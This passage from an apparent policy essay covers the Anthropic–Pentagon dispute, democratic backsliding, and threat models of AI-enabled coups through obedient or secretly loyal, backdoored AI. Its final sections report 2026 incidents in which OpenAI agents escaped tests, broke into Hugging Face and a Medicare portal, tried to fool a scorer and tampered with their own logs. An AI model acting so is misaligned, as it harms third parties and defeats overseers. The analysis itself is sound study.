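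The difference between the laws explains much of this disagreement, but the two courts also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motives. The evidence of retaliation seems strong for the wider measures, because barring a housing regulator from using Claude did nothing to protect soldiers. It is weaker for the Pentagon's own contracts, because an army has good reason to avoid software that might refuse an order. But the Pentagon could have done that by choosing another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

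On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Biden's director of national intelligence, supported the request and called the Pentagon's process a sham (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

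The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had overturned three major pro-government rulings since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed only one win to endanger companies that rely on Claude for federal work.

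### What the other checks did

Anthropic's refusal was expensive. The company told Lin's court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. The refusal also gave Anthropic little control over what the Pentagon did, because the restrictions existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the armed forces used Claude and had no technical means to enforce the terms, so it had to trust the Pentagon to obey them.

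Rival companies weakened the refusal further by giving the government a way to use advanced AI without Anthropic's consent. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. On the day Anthropic was blacklisted, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included safeguards. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

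Some of the rivals' employees sided with Anthropic. Thirty-eight people from leading AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers, and employees of OpenAI and Google submitted a brief in Washington. In 2018, a petition by thousands of Google employees helped persuade Google not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The 2026 protest doesn't seem to have stopped any company from supplying the armed forces. Employees have less influence when the government has several suppliers, because their company's refusal would mostly benefit its competitors.

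Newspapers made the dispute public while the two sides were still negotiating. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's hostility "through the press" as one reason to consider it a threat, which later helped Anthropic prove retaliation. Civil liberties groups, including the ACLU and CDT, joined the case in their *Unopposed Motion* (2026). Customers could respond immediately, and that weekend Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

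Congress could have settled the underlying question by banning mass surveillance of Americans by AI. "All lawful uses" would then have excluded such surveillance, and Anthropic would have had less reason to object. Congress did write the laws that Hegseth used, and it required him to inform certain committees. His letters to them did not explain what milder measures he had considered. Voters could do nothing about the dispute until the November elections.

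American institutions did much more to protect Anthropic as a critic than to limit what the government could do with AI. With the courts' protection, the company stayed in business, continued to criticise the government and kept its civilian federal customers. But neither court ruled on whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Lin said the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked.

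### How Chinese companies resist the state

China's best-known dispute of this kind began similarly, in October 2020, when Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted what would have been the largest initial public offering in history, by his payments company, Ant Group. In April 2021 a regulator fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion. The company accepted the fine and publicly expressed gratitude, and Ma largely withdrew from public life.

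Both governments punished a company soon after its leader criticised them. But Anthropic could sue less than a week after the formal decision, and Amodei could keep arguing his case in public. A Chinese company has far less freedom to do either. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Companies can sue officials and sometimes win, but the law bars suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. Judges answer to the CCP, and in 2017 the country's most senior judge told them to reject judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea.

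Chinese courts sometimes restrain surveillance by businesses. In 2019 a law professor, Guo Bing, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that required visitors to use facial recognition, and the courts ordered it to delete his facial data. He could not realistically have won the same order against the police, whose use of facial recognition matters most in Xinjiang.

Companies have more success when they resist quietly. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give their customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. In April 2023 regulators proposed requiring everything a chatbot produced to be true and accurate, which no AI company could have guaranteed. After companies and academics objected, the final rules required only effective steps to improve accuracy, and they exempted systems the public could not use.

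Chinese companies can delay, bargain over and soften rules that would hurt their business, particularly when officials also want the industry to grow. No Chinese AI company seems to have publicly refused a demand from the army or the security services. Companies may refuse in private, but journalists and other companies cannot support a refusal they don't know about. Chinese employees and newspapers also have difficulty objecting publicly, and Chinese voters cannot replace the officials responsible.

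### Amodei's condition

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published a month before the blacklist, Amodei proposed limiting his own strategy of arming democracies with AI. He argued that they should use it for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

He applied this condition to four uses. He considered mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people completely illegitimate. He considered autonomous weapons and AI that makes strategic decisions harder cases, because a democracy might need them to defend itself. His main worry about the weapons was that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation and use it to end democracy.

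Amodei also argued that the American constitution wasn't enough. The government could probably record conversations in public places legally, but until now it has had little use for so many recordings because nobody could listen to them all. AI could transcribe them, compare them and estimate the political loyalties of millions of people. He therefore wanted new laws on civil liberties, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

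Amodei's condition protects citizens better than foreigners. The Pentagon's contract banned mass surveillance of Americans, but Claude could still analyse intelligence about everyone else. Comparing a democracy with autocracies is also a poor way to judge the harm it does abroad, because democracies have bombed cities and invaded countries without becoming dictatorships. A president could claim to meet the condition while using AI to plan another war like the one in Iraq.

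Another objection is that nobody is in a position to enforce the condition. A company cannot see inside secret systems, and the government can replace it with a more compliant one. Courts decide whether an action is legal, not whether it makes a country resemble its enemies. Voters cannot judge a programme they don't know about. Congress is best placed because it can pass laws, demand documents and withhold money, but its members must be willing to use those powers.

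A technical solution is to train the AI to refuse, so that the limit works even where no outsider can watch. The appeals court's reasoning makes this risky for a company, since Katsas treated training Claude to refuse tasks as what made it a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government might now use the same law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A government could also train its own model without such limits.

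### An unelected company and an elected government

Hegseth made the opposite objection, writing that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more moderate version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline to work for it. But he thinks a supplier the armed forces depend on creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

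This is a serious argument, and it becomes stronger as AI becomes more powerful. Suppose one company had AGI, no other supplier came close, and the government relied on that company's AGI to run the armed forces. The company's terms of service would then restrict the state as firmly as a law, although no voter had approved them. Even if the company's first restrictions were wise, its next chief executive might use the same power for personal ends. Amodei himself includes AI companies in his list of threats.

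The argument was weaker in the actual dispute because Anthropic had competitors, was not trying to choose the Pentagon's targets, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Declining to sell a product for certain purposes is also very different from ruling a country. Most people would not say that a doctor who refuses to take part in executions has usurped the government's authority over criminal justice.

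Private people's ability to refuse a government's demands is also a check on its power that elections cannot replace. Once AI can replace soldiers and police who might disobey, the companies that build it are among the few groups whose cooperation a government still needs. If the government can punish those companies severely for refusing, it has removed one more check on its power.

Ideally, Congress would set the limits and companies would remain free to refuse work without further punishment. A refusal would then mainly give Congress time to update the law. Whether this could work depends partly on how quickly Congress responds to what voters want.

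### Public opinion and AI policy

Americans have said for years that they want stricter rules. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of respondents, including majorities of both parties' supporters, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 58% of Americans worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

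These opinions may not be very firm, since people can favour safety in a survey without giving anything up. Most of the questions were about controlling companies, and someone who wants stricter rules for chatbots may still want the armed forces to have every advantage over China.

Federal policy has moved in the other direction for most of that time. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the executive order behind Biden's AI rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state laws about AI, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, after governors and state officials from both parties objected. Another attempt failed in December, and Trump then signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

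States have responded more to public demand. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one the next year. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law. These laws are progress, but states cannot control how the Pentagon uses AI.

Congress has acted where the harm was easy to understand and few interests opposed a law. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. The House passed the bill 409 to 2. Congress has been much slower to regulate the most powerful models. Public opinion seems to have been more effective at stopping Congress from weakening the rules than at getting it to write new ones.

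*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), a broader study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 proposed policies, suggests why. It found that the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect on what the government did after accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich usually want the same things, and that the middle class gets its way almost half the time when they disagree. Both sides would expect popular rules to be hard to pass when a wealthy industry opposes them.

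The AI industry has spent heavily on politics, but it is divided over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group funded by investors and by OpenAI's president, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours stricter rules. Voters who wanted stricter rules therefore had a wealthy company on their side, though it had its own commercial interests.

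On 29 September 2026, four days after Anthropic's defeat in Washington, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed an accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord moved the White House a little closer to public opinion, but a summer of alarming incidents at AI companies may have influenced Trump more than any poll did. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and its promises restrain the companies but not the government.

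The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections is weak evidence of what voters think about AI. Vance did not mention AI when he explained the defeat. A voter who disliked both the war in Iran and the treatment of Anthropic had only one vote to object to both, and most people probably cared more about the war.

The result could still matter for AI, because from January 2027 committees led by the opposition will be able to question Hegseth under oath and demand the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI and other suppliers. Passing laws will be harder, because Congress would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to ban mass surveillance by AI or to stop a defence secretary from blacklisting a company for refusing to help with it.

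## AI-enabled coups and whether a democracy would stay one

The case for a democratic controller depends on its leaders continuing to answer to voters, courts and a legislature. Control of AGI might free them from all three. A democracy could then be the first to build AGI and stop being a democracy soon afterwards.

### Why rulers need other people

A ruler needs other people to carry guns, keep records, run power stations and pay taxes, and any of them can refuse.

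In December 2024, reluctant soldiers helped save South Korea's democracy. The elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops and police to the parliament. Lawmakers climbed the fences, and within about three hours they had voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. One general later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April and said the vote had succeeded partly because citizens resisted and the soldiers and police were half-hearted. V-Dem lists South Korea among the countries that became significantly more democratic in 2025.

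Officials and workers can stop a coup too. In March 1920, rebel soldiers took Berlin and drove out Germany's elected government. Civil servants ignored the rebels' orders, the central bank would not give them money, and about 12 million workers went on strike. The rebels gave up within five days.

These defences often fail. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Refusal also has to be widespread to work. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against demonstrators in Beijing. The army imprisoned him and found other commanders, whose soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

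AI could make it much less likely that refusals block an illegal order. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 100 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. All of them will obey less than 1% of the time. If 100 copies of one AI model replace the officers, the copies will probably all make the same choice. If they do, and the chance of refusal is still 5%, they will all obey 95% of the time.

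In a comment on Tomás B.'s post, JenniferRM argued that even Donald Trump's most loyal subordinates grew up in a free society under the rule of law, and that this limits what they will do for him. An AI system has no such upbringing, so it will have scruples about a coup only if its developers train it to have them.

Workers and taxpayers also influence governments, but more slowly. The notes to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, a podcast interview with the researcher Tom Davidson, link the growth of democracy to the Industrial Revolution. Countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use the new technology and stay competitive, and AGI could end that need. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a similar argument by comparing AGI to oil. A government funded by oil has less need to tax its people, and so less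 reason to listen to them.

The evidence on whether oil makes countries less democratic is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and found no sign that oil was the cause. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government gets a large income from sources other than taxing its citizens. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to run the country, so it hasn't shown whether a democracy would survive if its government could do without their taxes and work, as AGI might allow.

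### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways AI would make this easier.

The most direct way to carry out an AI-enabled coup is for a leader to replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. An elected president could begin this openly. He might say that AI is cheaper than civil servants and faster than soldiers, and that a foreign rival is already using it, and he might be right. Congress might pay for it. The danger is that the systems might obey the president when his instructions conflict with the law. American officers swear an oath to the constitution, but an AI system will follow whatever order of priorities its designers gave it. If they copied the chain of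 command, the system would put the president's orders first.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A few people at an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everybody else, and the government might then install it throughout the armed forces. The company's chief executive could do this for himself or as a favour to a politician. Once AI did most AI research, a model with a secret loyalty might pass it on to its successors, and few humans would be following the work closely enough to notice.

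This is the most speculative of the three, but experiments support part of it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Loyalty to a person would be much harder to build in, because the model would have to identify that person's interests in situations nobody had foreseen.

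The other route is exclusive access to very capable AI. Officials or company executives might have the only systems that could plan strategy, persuade people or break into computers far better than any human. They could use them to outmanoeuvre opponents until nobody could stop them. An elected government could gain exclusive access without anyone intending a coup, since secrecy is normal in defence projects and there are good reasons to restrict dangerous models. For example, Anthropic had good reasons to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners.

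A shortage of robots may be the best reason to doubt that any of this will happen soon. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, and replacing even a fraction of them with robots would take years and show up in budgets. Jeffrey Ding's finding that armies adopt new technology slowly is also reassuring. However, a coup doesn't require an entire army, and software could take over the work of analysts, censors and administrators long before robots could replace infantry.

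### Safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to forbid their models to help with coups, enforce those rules against their own staff, check models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several groups that can watch one another. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

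Using AI from several suppliers offers limited protection against a coup unless each model is likely to refuse to help. If a coup needed the cooperation of five independent models, each with a 5% chance of refusing, all five would still obey 77% of the time. If each had a 90% chance of refusing, all five would obey about once in 100,000 attempts. The protection therefore depends heavily on what developers train the models to refuse. Well-trained AI could even make coups harder than they are now, because every copy of a model would refuse.

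Deciding what counts as a coup is difficult. South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. The Constitutional Court concluded that no such emergency existed when President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, but it took four months to reach that conclusion. AI soldiers would have had to decide that night. A simpler rule, such as never using force against a legislature, might work better than an instruction to obey the law.

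Checks for secret loyalties seem feasible if inspectors have enough access. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to have a hidden goal. Three teams found the goal. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could examine its inner workings and training data. Outside inspectors would need similar access, and a government might refuse it on national security grounds.

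These safeguards would restrain the same people who are best placed to adopt them. A president who wanted personal control would be unlikely to order his AI to disobey him, and after the appeals court's decision against Anthropic, a company may hesitate to build in refusals that the Pentagon dislikes. Congress could require the safeguards by law, which would be easier before anyone knew which president would have AGI.

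Some people think most developers would not go along with a seizure of power. In Tomás B.'s thread, mako yass argued that most of the leading companies would consider it unacceptable to withhold AGI from the public. Mateusz Bagiński said an obedient AGI might make a country more democratic by finding better ways to combine people's preferences. In reply, sanyer said AGI would most likely serve whoever built or controlled it, and that this group would have little reason to be loyal to everyone else. Both hopeful arguments depend on the choices of a fairly small number of people. If AI did most of the employees' work, fewer of them would have to agree to a bad plan.

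### American democracy in 2025

The United States would begin with weaker defences than it had a few years ago. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025, and its world ranking fell from 20th to 51st. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores V-Dem has recorded since 1789 show a larger one-year fall. According to Nord and colleagues, Viktor Orbán took more than four years to do similar damage in Hungary, and Narendra Modi took about a decade in India.

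The parts of the index that fell, each on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

| Aspect of American democracy | Before (2023 or 2024) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that Congress places on the president | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Limits that courts place on the president | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |

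Congress's oversight fell most, and an AI-enabled coup would be easiest to hide from a Congress that doesn't investigate. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. He dismissed inspectors general, the officials who look for wrongdoing inside the government, at 17 or more agencies. Nord and colleagues also say he removed senior people at the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the FBI for lack of personal loyalty. A leader who does this is seeking loyalty that AI could supply more completely, because the new officials can still refuse an order, even if they are less likely to.

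V-Dem's scores for elections did not change, because its experts assess elections only in the years when they take place. The 2025 scores therefore describe the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. They called the 2026 midterms decisive and saw some worrying signs beforehand, including the Justice Department's demands for voter lists from nearly every state and its lawsuits against 24 that refused. Trump's party then lost both chambers of Congress. A government that had gained control of the elections would hardly have let its own party lose, though the result doesn't prove that every contest was fair.

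Other ratings support V-Dem's conclusion, though they differ in degree. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks several hundred of their colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 54 in September 2025. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave the United States 94 out of 100 for 2010 and 84 for 2024, so part of the decline came before Trump's second term. Pew Research Center reports that about seven in ten Americans are dissatisfied with how their democracy works.

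All three ratings depend on experts' judgement, and critics doubt that it is reliable. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that experts may have become gloomier about democracy in general. They looked at facts that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that they found no evidence of growing pessimism among their experts, and that simple facts miss subtler ways of weakening democracy, such as pressuring newspapers. American political scientists also lean towards the Democrats, which might make them harsher on a Republican president.

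V-Dem combines several experts' ratings to limit the influence of any one person. It puts the American score for 2025 between 0.51 and 0.62, with about a one in three chance that the true value is outside that range. Knutsen and three of V-Dem's other principal investigators criticise the *Democracy Report* for "inflated language" and stress that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change that year. But they call the American decline the big story of 2025 and agree that it was the largest in the country's history. It is therefore fairly certain that the score fell, but the exact size of the fall is less certain, particularly because a Congress run by the president's party may fail to oppose him simply because it agrees with him.

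China is still far less democratic than the United States on every measure. It scores about 0.04 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, among the lowest in the world, and Freedom House gave it 9 out of 100 for 2024. But the gap between the two countries on V-Dem's index shrank by a quarter in 2025, from about 0.71 to 0.53, because the US score fell while China's stayed the same.

### Whether the head start would last

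Many more groups could resist a coup in the United States than in China. State governments run American elections and have their own police and courts. Federal judges have blocked many of Trump's orders. Opposition parties, newspapers and private companies can object publicly, and so can ordinary citizens. About 7 million people joined some 2,700 protests against Trump on 18 October 2025. A leader who wanted absolute power would have to defeat or bypass most of these groups, and one of them might well raise the alarm in time.

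Elections remove leaders who are planning to seize power as well as those who govern badly. By Nord and colleagues' count, roughly 70% of recent episodes of democratic decline have reversed, and most of the reversals came around the end of the first electoral cycle.

A coup would leave a small group in power that nobody can vote out, which is roughly the situation an authoritarian controller would start with. The risk of a coup therefore makes a democratic win less valuable, but it is a poor reason to prefer an authoritarian one. AI could also concentrate power further in Beijing. Xi Jinping needs the army and many of the roughly 200 full members of the CCP's Central Committee to carry out his decisions, but he might not need them if he had a loyal AI workforce.

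These are good arguments, but they depend on institutions having time to act. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. If AGI arrived in January 2028, he would have about ten months before the next presidential election and a year before his successor took office. Afterimage, who thought the best argument for America was that Trump would be replaced, added that the situation was not hopeful if powerful AI appeared before that happened, because governments would probably take control of the leading projects.

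American institutions rarely work that fast. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, and the case was still unresolved in late November. Voters took eight months to punish Trump's party for the war in Iran, even though they had known about it from the first day. If an intelligence explosion were as fast as Leopold Aschenbrenner expected, a secret government project could give a president a decisive advantage over other Americans before a court held its first hearing.

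The head start would last much longer if AI spread slowly through the armed forces, as Ding would expect. The midterms have also improved the odds, since a president who received AGI in 2028 would face a more suspicious Congress than Trump did in 2025. But suspicion is a weaker protection than a law specifying whose orders military AI must refuse, and Congress has not passed one.

### Would a secure autocracy relax?

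If a ruler with AGI became impossible to remove, his subjects' lives would depend on how he used his power. One hopeful argument is that he would repress them less. Dictators censor newspapers and arrest critics because they fear losing power. If everyone knew that a revolt could not succeed, a ruler would have less to fear from a protest or a rude article and might tolerate both.

Some authoritarian regimes have become less repressive. The Soviet Union released huge numbers of prisoners after Stalin died in 1953, and China gave its people far more freedom to work, trade and travel after Mao died in 1976. Spain became a democracy after Francisco Franco died in 1975. V-Dem counts 18 countries that are becoming more democratic now. Ten of them started as autocracies, and seven of those have since become democracies.

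These cases are less reassuring about an autocracy with AGI. In Spain, the Soviet Union and China, the change followed a ruler's death. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could preserve a set of goals and enforce it for an extremely long time, so a ruler's death might change nothing. China's leaders after Mao also needed farmers, traders and scientists to cooperate in making the country richer. They allowed more freedom partly to get people to work well, and a government whose machines did the work would not have that reason.

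Ordinary people can sometimes force an autocracy to change course while it still depends on them. Mitchell_Porter argued in Tomás B.'s thread that if a Chinese leader became an unpopular dictator, the masses would push the party back on track. In late 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread to several Chinese cities, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. (The virus was also spreading too fast to contain.) With automated police, the government could have ignored the protesters.

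Greater security has not reliably made rulers gentler. Stalin had defeated all his serious rivals by 1937, yet his secret police executed about 680,000 people over the next two years. The CCP was richer and better armed in 2015 than it had ever been, and that summer its police detained or questioned about 300 human rights lawyers and activists. Both governments may have felt less secure than they looked, and a ruler with AGI might be the first to have no real reason for fear.

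The most direct evidence comes from *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), in which the political scientist Xu Xu studied the spread of digital surveillance across Chinese counties. Once local governments could watch people more closely, they spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods, whereas the hopeful argument predicts that they would relax. Xu argues that a government has to keep everyone fairly content when it can't identify its opponents, and that surveillance lets it find and arrest them instead.

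His study concerns officials who still had superiors to satisfy and unrest to prevent, so it is not conclusive evidence of how a completely secure ruler would behave. Such a ruler might well let people travel, joke about him and read what they liked. He would have much less reason to let them organise, because organised people might one day take his power away.

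## OpenAI's agent incidents and openness about AI accidents

An AI system that escapes its developers' control is dangerous under any government, and the damage depends partly on how soon somebody notices and stops it. In Tomás B.'s thread, Erich Grunewald supported his warning about Chinese secrecy by citing China's suppression of information about the origins of Covid. He granted that the United States had kept the Manhattan Project secret, but thought that was too long ago to be very informative. Two incidents in 2026 tested American openness. Both involved OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

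### Who found out, and when

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Neither incident seems to have done much lasting harm, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent in the Medicare incident had seen patients' records.

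The dates for the Hugging Face attack come mainly from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The dates for the Medicare breach come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11–13 July (peak of the attack) | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
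| The victim knows | By 16 July, from its own security team | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI knows | 20 July | By 12 August |
| The public hears of a break-in | 16 July | 24 September |
| The public hears that OpenAI was responsible | 21 July | 24 September |
| Detailed records appear | 26 August | 23 November |

OpenAI could have acted earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), one of OpenAI's teams saw in May that agents were using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

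Hugging Face detected the intruders itself. It told the police and the public before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents.

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's Medicare web portal, did not notice when an OpenAI agent breached it. OpenAI found the breach only because publicity about Hugging Face had led it to review its agents' activity, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI then waited four weeks before emailing Services Australia, at an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this took "way too long" (ITPro's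 *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

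The Australian government wasn't eager to publish either. On 18 September its officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask the company to say nothing publicly unless both sides agreed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach six days later. The emails showing this became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

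### What outsiders could check

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, and that the agents had been trying to steal the answers to a test. This account left out the months of missed warnings and was mostly wrong about what the agents were trying to do. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also found that the agents had tampered with records of their own actions.

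METR and Redwood published 91 pages on the incident, compared with OpenAI's 37. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and counted roughly 1,200 agents that had used an unauthorised message board and 700 that had joined the attack. But OpenAI asked them to look only at one week's events. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to judge the company's safeguards or its response. They could therefore correct OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not of what its staff did. METR told The Decoder that a thorough investigation would require running the models again, interviewing staff and searching the training data.

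OpenAI may not have had to reveal any of this. A California official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's new AI safety law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define reportable incidents using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers an AI that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether an incident meets those conditions.

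California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his claim that the company had published 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators about more than 80. If so, the public had heard of about a third of them. No court has tested the claim, and many of the incidents may have been trivial. OpenAI replied that every major AI company had found the same problem and that the state had singled it out (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Its rivals' announcements partly support this, since Anthropic and Meta both admitted within weeks of the Hugging Face attack that their own models had broken into real systems during tests.

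### The first Covid cases in Wuhan

The closest Chinese comparison is the start of the Covid pandemic, though it is far from a perfect match because a virus can spread without anyone making a mistake. On 30 December 2019, a Wuhan eye doctor named Li Wenliang warned former classmates in a private chat that several patients seemed to have SARS, a disease that had killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003. The next day the city announced 27 cases of pneumonia and said there was no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. Police then announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and on 3 January they made Li sign a statement saying his warning was false.

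China's national health officials told laboratories not to publish findings about the virus without permission. The Associated Press later found that government laboratories had decoded its genome more than a week before China released it, and that China did so only after a team in Shanghai published the genome without authorisation. The authorities closed the team's laboratory for "rectification" a day later. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS. The public learned on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

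China's leaders had tried to prevent this after SARS by building an electronic system through which hospitals could report outbreaks directly to Beijing, but in Wuhan local officials made hospitals go through them first. Wuhan's mayor later said on state television that he had needed permission from above to tell the public.

OpenAI was slower to disclose than China. Australia waited almost twelve weeks for OpenAI's email, while three weeks passed between Li's warning and the public admission that Covid was contagious. But people outside OpenAI were free to demand answers, and Hugging Face did not need anyone's permission to reveal that it had been attacked. In Wuhan, the police silenced some of the people who could have corrected the official account. Outside investigators have also learned much less about the Wuhan outbreak than about OpenAI's incidents. In June 2025, advisers to the World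 Health Organization said that China had still not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or details of the safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories.

Studies of everyday Chinese government suggest that Wuhan was not an isolated case. Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen obtained internal reports in which a Chinese monitoring agency summarised online complaints for senior officials. They found in 2018 that the agency tended to leave out accusations of corruption against lower officials and their associates, even though anyone could read the complaints online. From 2004, China gave each province a maximum number of accidental deaths and held back the careers of officials who exceeded it. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that the reported totals then clustered just below the limits, which suggests that some officials were adjusting the numbers.

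Openness does not guarantee a quick response. Once Beijing accepted the danger, it locked down Wuhan within three days. Britain and most American states had the same information by late January but waited until March to impose their own restrictions. Taiwan, also a democracy, began inspecting flights from Wuhan on 31 December.

### What Chinese AI companies disclose

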